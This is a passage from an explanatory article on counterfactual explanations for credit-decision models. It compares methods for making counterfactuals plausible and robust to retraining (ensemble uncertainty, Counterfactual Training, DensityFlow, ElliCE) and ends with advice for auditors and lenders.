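Schut and colleagues had already tried to make counterfactuals realistic by using the classifier itself instead of a separate generative model. Their classifier is an ensemble of networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to disagree far from the training data, where little constrains them, and this disagreement reflects *epistemic* uncertainty. Where classes overlap, even a perfect model could not predict the class with certainty, which is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. A counterfactual with little uncertainty of either kind should be realistic and unambiguous.

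Schut and colleagues prove that the search doesn't need a penalty for uncertainty. Maximising the ensemble's average probability for the target class is enough, because no uncertainty remains when that average is 1. A high average also means that the networks agree. If ten networks average 0.99, none can be below 0.90, because the other nine can contribute at most 1 each.

At each step, the search finds the feature with the greatest influence on the average prediction and changes it by a fixed amount. It stops when the average passes a threshold. It has no distance penalty and relies on changing one feature at a time to keep the total change small.

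Schut and colleagues measured realism with IM1, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, their method scored 0.98 and Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method scored 1.12. On breast cancer data, the scores were 0.89 and 2.81, although the prototype method did worse there than in its original paper. Adding networks to the ensemble made the digits more realistic, up to about ten networks. Adversarial training, in which the networks also learn to classify slightly altered images correctly, improved realism further but led to more changes to the input.

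The method depends on the model being uncertain about unrealistic inputs. A single ordinary network is often confident about them, which explains the odd 7 in Altmeyer and colleagues' example. In their California Housing test, with either ensemble, the method's counterfactuals were no more realistic than the plain search's.

Sokol and colleagues have since developed the idea by treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Their search reduces epistemic uncertainty from the start and aleatoric uncertainty once the target class has a probability of at least one half. It adds up the uncertainty over a small region around the counterfactual instead of measuring it at a single point.

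### Training for plausible counterfactuals

If a model's quality limits its explanations, developers can train it with explanations in mind. Altmeyer and colleagues review two earlier attempts. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani train models so that people who are refused are very likely to have some way to get approved. CounterNet trains a classifier together with a network that generates its counterfactuals.

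Altmeyer and colleagues aim at plausibility itself in *Counterfactual Training*. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for the current version of the model and pair each one with a random real member of the target class. An extra term in the training objective,

$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+, y^+) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x', y^+)$$

lowers the energy of the real case $x^+$ and raises that of the counterfactual $x'$. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two effects cancel out. The early steps of each search, where no feature has changed much, serve as adversarial examples that the model must still assign to the original class.

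They tested the trained models with ECCCo, so that any gain in realism would come from the model. The counterfactuals' average distance from real members of the target class fell by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets and hardly changed on Adult. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole sets of cases, fell by 25% to 63% on all four. The reduction of "up to 90%" in the paper's introduction comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles.

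Training on counterfactuals from REVISE usually brought smaller gains than training on those from ECCCo, and sometimes made the model's counterfactuals less realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues had expected this, because a model can't learn much about its own faults from examples that depend largely on a separate autoencoder.

The models became harder to explain in one respect, because fewer searches reached the target class. The share that did fell from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on a dataset of credit-card defaults. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more counterfactuals, and that losing easily found adversarial ones does no harm. But the realism scores cover only valid counterfactuals, so they leave out the people for whom the search failed. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped substantially.

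Training can also make a model rely less on a feature that people can't change. The method ignores differences in that feature when it compares counterfactuals with real cases, so only the other features count toward realism. Protecting age in this way made valid counterfactuals 66% closer on Give Me Some Credit and 44% closer on California Housing, but 18% farther away on the credit-card data. A related feature can still stand in for age, as years of work would for our 18-year-old applicant.

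A lender that retrains its model in this way changes who gets a loan as well as how it explains refusals. Retraining is reasonable before deployment, but it can't explain a decision that an earlier model already made.

### Why a typical case tends to survive a new model

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and an applicant may need a year or more to follow a counterfactual's advice. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) calls a counterfactual *robust* to a change of model if the old and new models give it the same class. Since no counterfactual is robust to every change, the paper requires it to be robust with at least a minimum probability under a stated kind of change, such as a new random seed or slightly different training data.

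The example that showed the drawback of a density threshold also shows why counterfactuals more typical of the target class are more likely to survive retraining. The factual's class was centred at 0, the target class at 4, and the boundary was at 2. Suppose retraining moves the boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The plain counterfactual, at 2.00, fails half the time. A threshold set at the density that 95% of the target class exceeds excludes only outliers and gives almost no protection, because it moves the counterfactual only to 2.04, where it still fails 42% of the time. A threshold set at the density that 75% exceeds moves it to 2.85, where it fails about once in 100,000 times.

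Distance from the boundary is one reason, and the amount of data is another. Accurate models have to agree where there are many recorded cases, but can differ where there are few. Tan and colleagues turn this into a bound on the chance that a randomly chosen model rejects the counterfactual:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\mu - t)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the counterfactual's average score across plausible models, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $t$ is the score needed for approval. If $\mu = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$, the chance of failure is at most 10% when $\sigma = 0.1$, but could be as high as 50% when $\sigma = 0.3$.

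The argument assumes that high density implies a small $\sigma$. In the paper's tests, disagreement between models rose sharply at low density on Adult, but the relationship was more erratic on HELOC. The bound also requires the average score to exceed the threshold. When a rare class overlaps heavily with a common one, even its most typical member may fall on the wrong side of every good model's boundary.

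### Evidence and cost

Several studies find that plausible counterfactuals are more robust than the closest ones, though they test different kinds of robustness. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) tested small disturbances and masked features, so its results are not evidence about retraining. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) reports that retraining invalidated a large fraction of counterfactuals, and warns that keeping them on the data manifold may not be enough to prevent this.

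DensityFlow, a method by Tan and colleagues, trains a generator that moves each applicant along a smooth path and penalises end points where the target class has low density. They measured how often its counterfactuals were valid across seven kinds of model, from nearest neighbours to boosted trees. On Adult, 90% were valid, compared with 75% for the best rival, and its counterfactuals were also closer to the factuals than any rival's. On HELOC, 76% were valid, slightly below the best rival's 77%.

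Removing the density guidance lowered the share on all four real datasets, from 90% to 82% on Adult and from 66% to 50% on a dataset of blood donors. But DensityFlow adjusts its generator to the same seven models it is later tested on. Without that adjustment, it reached only 77% on Adult. The 77% figure is a better guide to how it would do with a future model, since the generator can't be adjusted to a model that isn't available yet.

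The extra validity comes with a greater distance from the original input. On COMPAS, the average distance was about 0.75 with a very loose density requirement and 1.18 with the setting used in the main tests.

Turbal and colleagues approach robustness without using density. Their method, ElliCE, considers every model whose training loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best one. For a linear model with parameters $\hat\theta$, these models roughly fill an ellipsoid, and the lowest score that any of them gives a counterfactual is

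$$\hat\theta^\top x' - \sqrt{2\epsilon\, x'^\top H^{-1} x'}$$

The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. ElliCE looks for the nearest case whose lowest score still meets the threshold. For a neural network, it applies the same formula to the last layer.

The square root is an allowance for disagreement, which is larger for unusual combinations of features. With standardised features, it is roughly proportional to the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data. In the earlier income and savings example, the unusual combination was at a distance of 3.33 and the ordinary one at 2.00, so the allowance for the unusual one is about two-thirds larger.

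This links realism to robustness more firmly than the assumption by Tan and colleagues does, but the link is limited. The score and the allowance both grow as a case moves away from the centre, and in a favourable direction the score grows faster than the allowance. Every good model might approve an applicant with an income of £10 million, even though no borrower in the records earns close to that much.

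Plausible counterfactuals can also fail when the model changes. Turbal and colleagues counted a counterfactual as robust only if every model in a test group assigned it the target class. They made the groups by retraining with new random seeds, adding random noise to the weights, and altering the weights adversarially. On diabetes data, PROPLACE, which restricts its counterfactuals to mixtures of realistic cases, scored 48% with retraining, 19% with random noise and 8% with adversarial changes. Another method, ElliCE, scored at least 98% on each test.

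On the HELOC data, the methods chose counterfactuals from recorded cases, so all of them were realistic. Those from a competing method, T:Rex, survived new random seeds 83% of the time but almost never survived the other changes, while ElliCE's always survived. ElliCE's were 13% further from the factual than T:Rex's in the test with new seeds and 83% further in the adversarial test. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, guarding against a larger set of models always requires a counterfactual further from the factual.

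All of these tests replace one model with another that fits much the same data. They don't cover a lender that raises its approval threshold in a recession, or one whose new data come from people who followed its advice.

### Auditing and recourse

If a counterfactual stays the same whichever accurate model the bank uses, it explains little about the bank's particular model, but it is fairly safe advice for an applicant. Under Artelt and Hammer's conditions, it remains valid when the bank replaces one error-free model with another.

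Auditors should therefore put faithfulness before plausibility. It makes sense to start with the nearest valid counterfactual, with no features held fixed, since this is what exposed Bank B. Auditors should investigate odd results rather than filter them out. If an unusual combination could occur, as with the northerner on £25,000, the model may treat a real applicant the same way. It also helps to repeat the search on a second accurate model, because auditors learn nothing specific to the audited model from a counterfactual that is identical for both.

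For recourse, the most important requirements are that the applicant can make the change and that it will still get her approved when she applies again. Plausibility helps with the second, but a lender should also test its advice on several retrained models. The advice needn't work on all of them, because the safer it is, the more the applicant has to do. A lender could also spare applicants much of this extra effort by promising to approve anyone who follows its advice within a set period, but it would then have to be confident that the change makes people more likely to repay.

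A counterfactual can give good advice and still mislead the applicant about why she was refused. Suppose Bank B tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £40,000 and lived in the north. The statement is true, realistic and likely to survive retraining, but she may spend years trying to earn more when the bank refused her only because of where she lives. A refusal letter should give the reason for the decision separately from the advice.
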